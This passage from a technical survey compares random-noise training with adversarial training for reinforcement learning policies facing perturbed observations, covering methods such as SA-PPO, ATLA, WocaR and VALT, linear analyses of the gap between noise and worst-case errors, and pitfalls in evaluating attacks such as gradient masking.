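P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a),

which depends only on the true state and the attacker's choice. The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward, with a penalty for observations outside B(s) large enough that the best attacker never picks one. Zhang and colleagues use this construction to prove that a worst attack exists and never needs to act at random. It also means that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to search for the attack, which is the basis of the learned adversary.

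### Why no policy may be best everywhere

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every state and doesn't need to randomise. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that neither property is guaranteed once an adversary controls the observations. In each state, the policy can stay or move to the next state, with state 3 leading back to state 1. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 and 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. The adversary may report any state as any other.

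| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

Without an adversary, the first policy is the best one and earns 100 from every state. The adversary reduces its earnings to zero by reporting state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, so that every move is wrong. The coin-flipping policy ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot mislead it. Under attack, every deterministic policy does worse than the coin-flipping policy from at least one state.

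No single policy is best from all three states. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from state 2, as "always stay" does. To do that, it would have to stay whatever it observed, because otherwise the adversary would show it an observation that sometimes makes it move. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin earns 50.

This matters less for Hopper than it may seem, because every episode starts from nearly the same position and the policy can be trained to maximize the return from there. The larger difficulty is that standard methods improve a policy in all states together, which is no longer guaranteed to work here.

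The policies in the table also have no memory. If the adversary is fixed, the policy faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the observations follow a fixed rule. The best policy in such a problem usually depends on past observations and actions. For the small grid, Zhang and colleagues used a standard solver to compute a controller with eight memory states. It earned close to the maximum reward against the adversary that had defeated the policies in the table, though an adversary retrained against this controller might have lowered its reward.

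### Training on attacked observations

The most direct defence is to attack the policy while it trains. This adds a gradient computation at each attacked step, which noise training does not need. In the 2020 experiments on Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Humanoid, PPO policies trained this way scored below ordinary PPO both with and without an attack.

The attacks used in this training were bad at finding harmful perturbations. With PPO, they relied on its state-value critic, which is a poor guide to which actions are harmful. The multi-step attack then commonly used with action-value critics also mistakenly evaluated the policy's action as if the robot were really in the falsified state. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluating the action in the true state made the attack more successful.

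Poorly aimed attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because training on attacked observations also did badly with DDPG, a continuous-action algorithm that does learn an action critic. The training was also mostly ineffective for deep Q-learning on four Atari games. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attributed much of this failure to the weakness of attacks based on a critic's gradients, since a policy that has learned to handle weak attacks may still fail against strong ones.

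### Penalising the largest change in action

The SA regulariser (the penalty in SA-PPO) comes from a bound on how much an adversary can cost. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case value falls below the clean value by at most

α × max over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|.

D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If no permitted observation changes the policy's action probabilities, as in the extreme case of the coin-flipping policy, D and the loss are both zero.

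The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no perturbation in any state shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. It is mainly useful for identifying a quantity that training can reduce.

Total variation is awkward to compute for Hopper's Gaussian torques, so SA-PPO limits it through the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If every torque has standard deviation τ around the computed mean μ, the penalty is

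½ Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / τ²,

summed over the states visited in training. The extra computation is the inner maximum, found by a search or bounded from above for every state. DDPG outputs a single action with no spread, so its version penalises the largest distance that the action can move. For deep Q-learning, the penalty encourages the preferred action to keep a higher estimated value than every other action throughout B(s).

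Noise training penalises the average change in action, which can be tiny even when the largest change is not. Suppose one of Hopper's torques is 0.3 for nearly every observation in B(s) but jumps to −0.5 in a corner that makes up one ten-thousandth of the set. The squared change in the corner is 0.64, but the average under uniform noise is only 0.000064. Bishop's approximate penalty is zero because the policy is flat at the true observation. The SA regulariser uses the full 0.64 if its search finds the corner, but a gradient search could miss it because the gradient is zero over most of the set. The version based on linear bounds always accounts for the corner, though it may overestimate the change.

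Neither kind of penalty accounts for where the robot is heading. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow and the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A policy can respond smoothly to every reading and still take the narrow bridge, where a small steering error is fatal. The wide bridge's advantage becomes apparent only when the algorithm considers the possible consequences of later errors.

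### Training a second network to attack

ATLA, the alternating scheme described earlier, accounts for later errors because its adversary learns to lower the return of the whole episode. The published version alternates one PPO update of the policy with one of the adversary. The extra computation comes from solving a second reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary trains against a policy that keeps changing.

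The second learner can discover sequences of errors. It might first misreport Hopper's lean so that the robot lands awkwardly, and then misreport its foot speed so that it cannot recover. Noise training would almost never produce this sequence, but adversarial training produces it often enough for the policy to learn to counter it, for example by taking shorter hops.

Because the policy cannot be sure of the true state, Zhang and colleagues also gave it memory by using a recurrent network, trained over up to 100 steps at a time. Memory helped most when combined with adversarial training. Recurrent policies trained without an adversary remained fragile, which fits the earlier point that a filter learned for random errors may not help against persistent ones.

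ATLA and the SA regulariser address different weaknesses, and Zhang and colleagues combined them. In the four-legged Ant task, which has 111 readings, ATLA with an ordinary network did worse under attack than the regulariser alone. With that many readings to perturb, the adversary is harder to train, and the policy network can be oversensitive in more directions. Adding the regulariser to recurrent ATLA gave the best result under attack in all four tasks.

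A later variant, PA-ATLA, makes the adversary's problem smaller. As Nakanishi and colleagues describe it, the adversary learns only which way to push the policy's action, and a numerical search then finds an observation that pushes it that way. In Hopper, the adversary would choose a direction for three torques instead of errors in 11 readings.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaces the second learner with a second critic. An observation error can do harm only through the policy's action, so the paper's method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), only has to determine which actions an attacker could cause, without finding the observation that causes each one.

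1. For each next state s′ in the training data, compute lower and upper limits on the policy's output over all observations in B(s′). The set of actions between these limits is A(s′).
2. Within A(s′), find the action a′ with the lowest estimated worst-case value. For continuous actions, this takes about 50 gradient steps.
3. Train the second critic, Q̲, towards the target r + γ min Q̲(s′, a′), where r is the observed reward.
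4. Update the policy to favour actions that both the ordinary critic and Q̲ rate highly.

Suppose Hopper is about to land and the policy chooses a knee torque of 0.4, which leads to a future return of 2000. If an attacker could lower the torque to 0.1 and the return to 600, the second critic learns from the 600. Another way of landing might have a clean value of only 1900 but never fall below 1700, whatever torque the attacker causes. Training with both critics can make the policy prefer this second landing. Noise training would estimate the average return over random errors, which might still favour the first.

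WocaR also weights the smoothness penalty by how much the choice of action matters in each state, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest estimated action values. In Pong, this gap is large when the ball is near the policy's paddle and small when it is far away, but an unweighted penalty treats both cases the same. Timing also mattered in Kos and Song's attacks, which did most of their damage when the policy was close to scoring.

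WocaR needs no extra episodes to train an attacker, because the second critic learns from experience the policy has already collected. Unlike noise training, it does need the limits on the policy's output and the search within them.

### Using the policy's own critic as the attacker

ATLA fits poorly with off-policy algorithms, which learn quickly by reusing stored experience many times. Its learned adversary needs fresh episodes against the current policy, but an off-policy algorithm changes the policy constantly. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this conflict with virtual alternative training (VALT), a 2025 method built on the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC).

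The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward, so the attacker's value function is provably the negative of the policy's value function under attack. One critic can therefore serve both, and the attacker never has to run episodes of its own.

VALT also replaces the absolute worst case with a softer one. Its attacker tries to lower the return but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution p, here uniform noise within the radius. Let V(s, ŝ) be the expected future return when the true state is s and the policy sees ŝ, and let α now be the weight on the penalty. For one choice of penalty, the best attacker has an exact formula:

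ν(ŝ | s) = p(ŝ | s) exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A large α gives almost uniform noise, and a very small α gives almost only the worst observation. Noise training and worst-case training are thus the two ends of a single scale.

Suppose again that one perturbation in 10,000 causes a fall, and that a fall reduces future return by 1000 points. At α = 1000, the attacker picks a harmful perturbation on about three steps in 10,000, only slightly more often than random noise would. At α = 109 it picks one on half the steps, and at α = 50 on nearly all of them. The formula can make a rare error common in training because it uses the critic's estimate of the harm, which noise training doesn't compute.

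One version of the method, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes uniform noise with a fixed share of worst-case observations found by gradient search. Both needed half a million environment steps on Hopper. For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues built an alternating method that trains the policy with SAC and the adversary with PPO, and it needed 5.5 million steps.

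VALT still uses random noise. The robot collects its experience under uniform noise because a gradient search at every step would be slow, and VALT applies the computed errors when the critic and policy learn from the stored data. Training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed observations generally worked well, but on Ant, training VALT-SOFT entirely on perturbed observations made the policy so pessimistic that learning broke down. The stored experience also differs from what the current policy would meet under the computed attack, a mismatch Nakanishi and colleagues leave to future work.

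### Whether an approximate worst case is enough

None of these methods finds the true worst case for a robot like Hopper, so a sceptic can say that they too train against a sample of errors, just one that takes more computation to produce. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their learned adversary, because a neural network trained for a limited time may not find the best attack. A policy that withstands this adversary may therefore still fail against another.

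The policy may also adapt too closely to the attacker it trained with. In Walker2d, Liang and colleagues observed that a PA-ATLA policy had learned to hop on one leg, which they suggest may be a sign of overfitting to a particular attacker. Their own policy lowered its body instead, which looks like a more general defense. However, this comparison of gaits doesn't show that the hopping policy would fail against other attacks.

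WocaR errs in the opposite direction. Its limits include every action an attacker can cause and perhaps some that no attacker can, so the minimum over them is guaranteed to be at or below the true worst case, but only if the second critic is exact. In practice the critic is another trained network. The evidence for its accuracy is that its estimates rose and fell with the measured return under the strongest attack, though on a different numerical scale.

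It is sometimes possible to prove that an attack within a given limit cannot lower a policy's return. For Atari policies trained with the bound-based SA regulariser, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions certified not to change under any perturbation of up to 1/255 per pixel. It was 100 per cent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner. An attacker that cannot change any action in an episode cannot lower its return. The version trained with gradient search also kept a perfect Pong score under attack, but none of its actions could be certified. Zhang and colleagues consider a guaranteed return out of reach for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

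But a training attack can be more useful than noise even if it doesn't find the worst perturbation. If one perturbation in 10,000 makes Hopper fall and an imperfect attacker finds a harmful one on a tenth of its attempts, the attacker causes falls 1000 times as often as random noise would. That advantage shrinks as harmful perturbations become more common. If a tenth of all perturbations caused a fall, random noise would cause falls just as often as the attacker, with far less computation.

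## How much weaker random noise is than the worst case

How rarely random noise produces a harmful error depends on how the policy combines its readings. The easiest case to analyze is a linear policy, which multiplies each reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It has no sudden jumps for an attacker to exploit, yet an attacker still does far more damage than random noise of the same radius. The same is true of any policy that is roughly linear near the true state.

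### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Suppose a policy computes one torque as w₁s₁ + … + w_d s_d, where d is the number of readings. An observation error δ shifts the torque by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. An ℓ∞ attacker sets each δᵢ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of wᵢ, so that every term pushes the same way. The worst shift is therefore

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Under uniform noise of the same radius, each error has variance ε²/3. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the shift has a standard deviation of

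ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²)/√3 = ε‖w‖₂/√3.

Dividing the first by the second gives √3 ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If all the weights have the same size, this ratio is √(3d).

The table gives the ratio for the four robots that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021, at the radii they used, and for an Atari policy that takes four frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input. The last column gives the half-width that uniform noise would need for its standard deviation to equal the worst shift.

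| Task | Inputs d | Ratio √(3d) | Radius ε | Half-width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 5.7 | 0.075 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 7.1 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| Ant | 111 | 18.2 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | 291 | 1/255 | 1.14 |

With 11 equal weights, uniform noise within the radius changes the torque by more than half the worst-case shift on about 0.3 per cent of steps, or roughly three times in a full Hopper episode. With 111 equal weights, this happens less than once in 10¹⁷ steps.

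### How many readings carry the weight

The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. If one reading carries all the weight, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ are equal and the ratio is only √3, or about 1.7, however many other readings there are. If each weight is half the size of the one before, the ratio is about 3, even with 111 readings. So the number of readings that matter is closer to (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)² than to d.

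*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a similar result for linear classifiers. For ℓ∞ errors, uniform noise that changes the predicted class with a given small probability must be larger than the smallest error that can change it by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the weight vector, up to constants that depend on the chosen probability. If w points in a random direction, this factor is about 0.8√d for large d, which is close to the √d for equal weights.

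In a newly initialised neural network, the worst-case error has a larger effect relative to random noise as the number of inputs, d, grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain why with a single neuron in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Standard initialisation gives each of the neuron's d weights a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the variance of the output constant. Random errors then have about the same effect whatever d is, while the effect of the worst ℓ∞ error is the sum of d terms of size about 1/√d, so it grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth at initialisation for most common network architectures. In their experiments on image classifiers, this growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

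Training on noise reduces sensitivity through the Jacobian penalty, but it can also spread the weights more evenly. Suppose ten sensors all measure Hopper's lean. A policy could put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.1 on each. Under uniform noise, spreading the weight cuts the standard deviation of the shift in the policy's output from 0.58ε to 0.18ε, so noise training favours it. The worst-case shift is ε for both policies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on small FGSM errors instead penalises the sum of the absolute sensitivities, which is the same for both policies. The noise-trained policy therefore looks over three times more robust when tested on noise but is no more robust to attack.

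In Ant, the number of inputs can be misleading. Most of them are contact forces on the robot's body, which may always be zero when older versions of the task run on newer versions of the simulator, according to the documentation page for Gymnasium's *Ant*. According to a report on GitHub, 84 of the 111 inputs are always zero. For the remaining 27, the equal-weight ratio is 9 instead of 18.

However, dead inputs are harmless only if the attacker cannot alter them. In ordinary training, an input that is always zero produces no gradient for the weights attached to it, so they stay near their random starting values, and an attacker who can perturb all 111 inputs can exploit them. Noise training fills these inputs with random numbers, so the policy can learn to ignore them. This might be an advantage of noise training on Ant, even at a modest noise scale.

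The results for undefended PPO policies fit the general pattern. Uniform noise reduced Hopper's return by 1066 points and the strongest attack reduced it by 2531, so noise did 42 per cent as much damage. The figure was 43 per cent on Walker2d, 21 per cent on HalfCheetah and 6 per cent on Ant, which has by far the most inputs. This is only a rough check, because the radii differ and return is not proportional to the shift in torque. A Hopper that has already fallen cannot lose much more return, which raises the percentage for noise.

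*Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports a related pattern in simulated sumo wrestling, where the attacker can alter the victim's observations only by moving its own body. The attacker won far less often in matches between four-legged ants, where it controlled 15 of the victim's inputs, than in matches between humanoids, where it controlled 24. That fits the hypothesis that more inputs make a policy more vulnerable, but a humanoid is also much easier to topple than an ant.

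### Turning up the noise

The noise used in training can exceed the attack radius. For Hopper, a half-width of 0.43 would make the typical shift from noise as large as the worst-case shift at ε = 0.075. The noise in each reading would then have a standard deviation of 0.25, about a quarter of the reading's own standard deviation. That is a lot of noise, but a policy might still learn from such readings. If the shift from noise only needs to exceed the worst-case shift on one step in 20, a half-width of about 0.22 is enough.

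Larger noise is much less practical for the other tasks. The noise would need a standard deviation of 0.62 on HalfCheetah and 1.6 on Ant, where it would exceed the natural variation in the readings. On Atari, it would have to shift pixel values by up to 1.14 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, which would hide the picture.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robots and added Gaussian noise to the observations. Even mild noise seriously impaired learning on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. They also cite a 2022 study by Glossop and colleagues, who found on a cart-pole task that the same observation noise did far more damage during training than at deployment.

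Part of the problem is the training algorithm. Noise can speed up the loss of *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on both harder tasks, and its relative advantage grew with the noise. But it did not restore full performance, and on the humanoid all the methods did about equally badly at a noise level of 0.05. These experiments added noise to the raw readings, so 0.05 is not directly comparable with Hopper's 0.25. Tuning the noise scale for robustness may also require changes to the learning algorithm.

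Large noise is also too strong for a policy that relies on few readings. With Hopper's noise half-width set to 0.43, a torque that depends on a single reading would typically shift 3.3 times as far as an attacker could move it. Training would then make the policy more cautious than the attack requires and lower its clean return. The trainer could instead use a different noise scale for each reading, but would need to know which readings the policy relies on, and these change during training.

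Training with random noise also almost never exposes the policy to errors as small as the attacker's. If each of 11 readings has a random error of up to 0.43 in either direction, the chance that all 11 are within 0.075 of their true values is about one in 225 million. A policy that is not linear therefore has to be smooth enough for what it learns from large errors to carry over to small ones.

### The same gap in classifiers

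An Atari policy picks one of a few buttons, so it works much like an image classifier. An error matters when it moves the image across a *decision boundary*, where the preferred action changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) found that an error in a random direction has to be about √d times longer than the shortest error that crosses the boundary, where d is the number of inputs and length is measured in ℓ2. For linear classifiers, this holds however the weight is distributed across the inputs, because most of a random error's ℓ2 length falls on inputs that may not matter.

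For a nonlinear classifier, the result requires a boundary with little curvature. Take a point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere along the boundary. If r is the distance from the image to the boundary, the condition for random noise is

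κr ≤ 0.2/(ζd),

where ζ is a constant that depends on how confident one wants to be. At 80 per cent confidence with two classes, ζ is about 1,090, so the balls must have a radius of at least 5,450d times the distance to the boundary. For Hopper's 11 inputs that is about 60,000 times. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and a boundary could break it and still show the gap.

The guarantee is loose. At the same confidence, random errors must be at least 0.27√d times as long as the worst one. That factor is about 45 for four Atari frames but only 0.9 for 11 inputs, which guarantees nothing. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), an earlier paper, gives a similarly cautious figure for a linear example with 2,500 inputs, where √d is 50 and the noise has to be at least 15 times larger than the worst error.

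Measurements on real networks came much closer to the simple formula. Fawzi and colleagues restricted an attacker to m randomly chosen directions and predicted that the worst error it could find would be √(d/m) times as long as the true worst one. Across four networks trained on digits or photographs, with m as low as a hundredth of d, the average was within 10 per cent of that prediction. Franceschi and colleagues tested purely random uniform noise on a large photograph classifier and also found good agreement.

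These experiments also show that an attacker needs little control. An attacker who can choose freely among a random 1 per cent of the directions needs errors only 10 times longer than the worst case, while random noise on four Atari frames would need errors 168 times longer.

Policies may not have such flat boundaries. The patchwork of actions that Kos and Song found in Pong is hard to reconcile with low curvature. If boundaries run close to the image in many directions, random errors should cross them more easily, and the gap between random and worst-case errors should shrink. In Pong, random noise still had to be more than 20 times larger than FGSM errors to do serious harm, compared with the 73 times that the linear formula gives for equal weights on 42 by 42 pixels.

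### Errors that last

A classifier makes one decision at a time, whereas a robot's errors can accumulate over many steps. Let x be the distance that a robot has drifted from its path. At each step it reads x + δ and corrects a fraction k of what it reads, so its next position is

x′ = x − k(x + δ).

If k = 0.1 and an attacker holds δ at ε, the robot keeps correcting until its reading is zero, which happens at x = −ε. No other sequence of errors within the radius moves it further, since the largest possible shift is kε(1 + (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + …) = ε.

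Now let δ be uniform noise, drawn afresh at every step. The variance V of the robot's position settles where V = (1 − k)²V + k²ε²/3, which gives a standard deviation of

ε√(k/(3(2 − k))) ≈ 0.13ε.

Even with only one reading, the worst case shifts the robot about 7.5 times as far as random noise does. If the robot averaged 11 sensors with independent errors, the ratio would grow by a further factor of about 3.3, to 25. Noise would then have to be 25 times wider than the attack radius to shift the robot as far as the worst-case attack does.

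Training on independent noise also rewards lowering k here, even though that doesn't reduce the effect of a constant error. Lowering k to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation of the robot's position from 0.13ε to 0.04ε, but a constant error of ε still shifts the robot by ε. A policy that averages successive readings also reduces the effect of independent noise but not of a constant error.

Drawing the error once per episode removes much of this gap. The robot then settles at −δ, and since δ is uniform between −ε and ε, the robot's final position has a standard deviation of 0.58ε. The ratio falls from 7.5 to √3 because the errors on successive steps no longer cancel. An error that changes gradually has an intermediate effect. If the error keeps the same standard deviation but has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, the standard deviation of the robot's position is about 0.41ε.

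Some robotics researchers already train with errors that last a whole episode. Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023), in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a box to a target. They added two errors to each coordinate the policy received, one drawn at the start of the episode and the other at every step. Each error had a standard deviation of 1 millimetre for positions and 0.02 radians for the angle of the box. They chose this noise to imitate real sensors, but the error that lasts the whole episode also resembles an attack that noise drawn independently at each step would hardly ever produce.

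Attacks can succeed even when the errors change slowly. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) limits both the size of the perturbation and how much it may change from one step to the next, and reports that such attacks still noticeably harm policies trained to be robust. *TCRL* (2026) applies a similar limit to observation errors in tasks where the policy must also satisfy safety constraints. In the drift example, the attacker's best error is constant, so such a limit barely hinders the attack.

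An alternating error can do more harm than a constant one, however. If the robot overcorrects with k = 1.5, an error that alternates between +ε and −ε makes it swing as far as 3ε from the path, while a constant error still shifts it by only ε. With the same k, independent noise gives the robot's position a standard deviation of ε, and noise drawn once per episode gives only 0.58ε. Hopper's motion also swings back and forth, so its most harmful error may change sign with each hop. Training with a mixture of lasting and independent errors is safer when the most harmful timing is unknown.

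Random noise can also do more damage when its errors are correlated across readings. Franceschi and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with the same total variance harms a classifier more when it varies most along the direction in which the classifier is sensitive. If all of Hopper's weights had the same sign, giving all 11 readings the same random error would bring the ratio down to √3. If the signs were mixed, the shared error would partly cancel. Choosing the most damaging pattern requires knowing the signs of the weights, which a gradient attack computes.

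### When noise should be enough

These calculations, which use linear policies and a one-dimensional robot, suggest four conditions under which a noise-trained policy should match an adversarially trained one. Direct comparisons on robots, vehicles and games can test these predictions.

1. The policy's actions depend mainly on a few readings. Noise should then do better on Hopper than on Ant, and worst on Atari images, unless the policy learns to ignore most of the pixels.
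2. The policy responds smoothly across the whole range of the training noise, which may be several times wider than the attack radius. A policy with abrupt switches can pass training on large errors and still fail on a small one.
3. The trainer matches the noise to the task. Its scale should grow with the number of influential readings, and some of the error should last about as long as the robot takes to respond.
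4. The task has slack, meaning that moderately wrong actions cost little return. If the drifting robot has 2ε of room on each side of its path, the constant error does no harm. With room for only ε/2, it leaves the path at any k between 0 and 1, so adversarial training of k would not save it either. Slack also lets a policy keep learning under the larger noise that the other conditions may require. Hopper has few inputs but little slack, since a lean of 0.2 radians ends the episode.

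## How the choice of attack decides the comparison

Testing whether noise is enough requires an attack, and the choice of attack can reverse the result. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper policies in seven ways and attacked each with six methods at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.075. Five of the attacks were random noise, the critic-based attack, MAD, RS and the learned adversary. The sixth, Snooping, records 100 episodes of the policy's behaviour and trains a second network to imitate it. It then runs MAD on the imitator and adds the resulting errors to the real policy's observations.

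The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. "SA penalty" is the penalty on the largest change in action that SA-PPO uses.

| Training method | Clean | Random | Critic | Snooping | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 2234 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| PPO with memory | 3060 | 2410 | 2705 | 2234 | 2397 | 811 | 784 |
| PPO on critic-based attacks | 2755 | 2265 | 2681 | 1349 | 1395 | 1219 | 291 |
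| ATLA | 2559 | 2153 | 3497 | 1769 | 1679 | 2329 | 976 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 | 2710 | 3789 | 2509 | 2652 | 1130 | 1076 |
| ATLA with memory | 3487 | 3474 | 3524 | 3130 | 3081 | 1567 | 1224 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3291 | 3165 | 2073 | 2857 | 2814 | 2244 | 1772 |

(The first two Snooping results are identical down to their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Ordinary PPO loses a third of its return under random noise and four-fifths under the learned adversary. The ranking of the methods also changes with the attack. ATLA with memory and the SA penalty has the highest return under the learned adversary but ranks sixth out of seven under the critic-based attack.

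The learned adversary did the most damage to all seven Hopper policies, but it isn't always the strongest attack. Across the four robots in the 2021 experiments, RS did more damage than the learned adversary to 5 of the 28 policies, despite the many adversaries trained against each policy.

### A defence that did worse than no defence

In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues proposed the method in the third row. The resulting policy keeps 97 per cent of its clean return under the attack it trained on. It also does better than ordinary PPO under random noise and RS.

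Without the learned adversary, this policy's lowest return under any attack would be 1219, compared with 794 for ordinary PPO and 1130 for SA-PPO, so it would look like a better defence than SA-PPO. The learned adversary reduces its return to 291, less than half the undefended policy's return under the same kind of attack. On Walker2d the method also scored lower than ordinary PPO (733 against 1086), but on HalfCheetah and Ant it scored higher.

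This affects any claim that noise training matches adversarial training. Suppose a noise-trained Hopper policy had a worst-of-attacks return of 900. That would be three times the return of the policy trained on critic-based attacks and close to that of ATLA without memory, but only half that of the best method. A paper that used the 2018 method as its only adversarial baseline could report a clear win for noise, although even ordinary PPO beats that baseline on Hopper.

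The best method also has a recurrent network, which gives it memory, and a noise-trained policy could have one too. Memory alone raised ordinary PPO's score from 636 to 784. A noise-trained policy without memory should therefore be compared with SA-PPO, which scored 1076, and one with memory should be compared with the best method, which scored 1772.

### The missing row

None of the seven policies was trained with random noise, which appears in the table only as an attack. The experiments show that some forms of adversarial training beat ordinary PPO by a wide margin on Hopper, but they don't show how much of that gain a policy trained on uniform noise would achieve. With a well-chosen noise scale, its score could be near 636, near 1772 or somewhere in between.

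Nakanishi and colleagues retrained many of these defences in 2025 and attacked them again. Their version of the best 2021 method scored 1806, close to the original 1772. But their main comparison also lacks a policy trained only on noise. Both versions of VALT, their own method, train the policy on computed errors, so VALT's results don't show how well noise training works.

The missing row would be easy to add, but researchers who propose an adversarial method have little reason to include it, since they mainly want to beat earlier adversarial methods.

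### Gradients that mislead the attacker

An attack can fail because no harmful error exists within the radius, or because the attack can't find one. The measured return looks the same in both cases. When an attack that follows gradients fails for the second reason, the problem is called *gradient masking*. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) attributes it to gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction.

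Suppose one of Hopper's torques rises slowly as the lean reading increases, but drops by 0.9 if the reading falls by more than 0.05. The gradient at the true reading is positive, so FGSM adds the full radius of 0.075 to the reading and changes the torque by perhaps 0.02. PGD takes ten small steps in the same direction and reaches the same reading. An attacker who subtracted 0.06 would change the torque by about 0.9. Starting PGD from random points within the radius would help, since about one start in six would already be past the drop.

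*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence may depend on gradient masking even when its designers tried to avoid it. Noise training is especially suspect because it is supposed to make gradients smaller. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), many defences for image classifiers minimise gradients during training, which isn't enough to stop an attacker. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it still works if the gradient is small but accurate. When the gradient is almost zero, though, its signs are a poor guide to what happens further away.

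*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several checks for classifiers that can reveal the problem. An attack should do more damage with many steps than with one, and with a larger radius than with a smaller one. With no limit on the radius, it should always succeed. Attacking the network directly should also work better than transferring errors from a similar network. Another standard check, which *REGroup* (2020) uses, is to run attacks that don't need gradients.

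In the Hopper table, the critic-based attack *raised* the return of ATLA without memory from 2559 to 3497, so it was clearly a poor test of that policy. For the policy trained on critic-based attacks, Snooping did slightly more damage than MAD on all four robots, although MAD has access to the real policy and Snooping has only an imitation. This could be a sign of masked gradients, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, and because MAD tries to change the action rather than lower the return.

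The check against gradient-free attacks can also mislead in reinforcement learning. The learned adversary doesn't use the policy's gradients, and it beat every gradient-based attack on Hopper, even when the target was ordinary PPO. But it also optimizes over whole episodes, which could explain its advantage without gradient masking. A fairer check would compare two attacks with the same goal, such as MAD and a random search that both look for the observation that changes the action most.

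### Other ways an attack can be too weak

A multi-step gradient attack also needs enough steps. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) increased the number of PGD steps until the damage stopped growing, and settled on 25. This is a sensible way to decide how much computation to give any attack, although more steps don't help an attack that optimizes the wrong objective.

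MAD ignores whether a change in action does any harm. A large change in Hopper's torques in mid-air may matter less than a small one on landing. On Ant, MAD reduced ordinary PPO's score from 5687 to 1759, RS reduced it to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot run the wrong way. A defence tested only with MAD can appear robust because it withstands large changes in action, even if smaller, well-timed ones would defeat it.

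The critic-based attack can be stronger against one policy than another for reasons unrelated to robustness. Nakanishi and colleagues tested it on policies trained with SAC, whose critic does rate actions. On HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policy kept a return of at least 1823 under every attack tested, while the learned adversary brought the undefended policy down to −51. With the critic-based attack alone, adversarial training would have appeared to make the policy worse, because that attack left the undefended policy with a return of 3424 and the adversarially trained one with 1823.

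Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that critics trained with an adversary estimate the consequences of attacks better and are therefore more useful to an attacker. If so, a critic-based attack would be unfairly weak against a noise-trained policy, whose critic has learned only about average errors.

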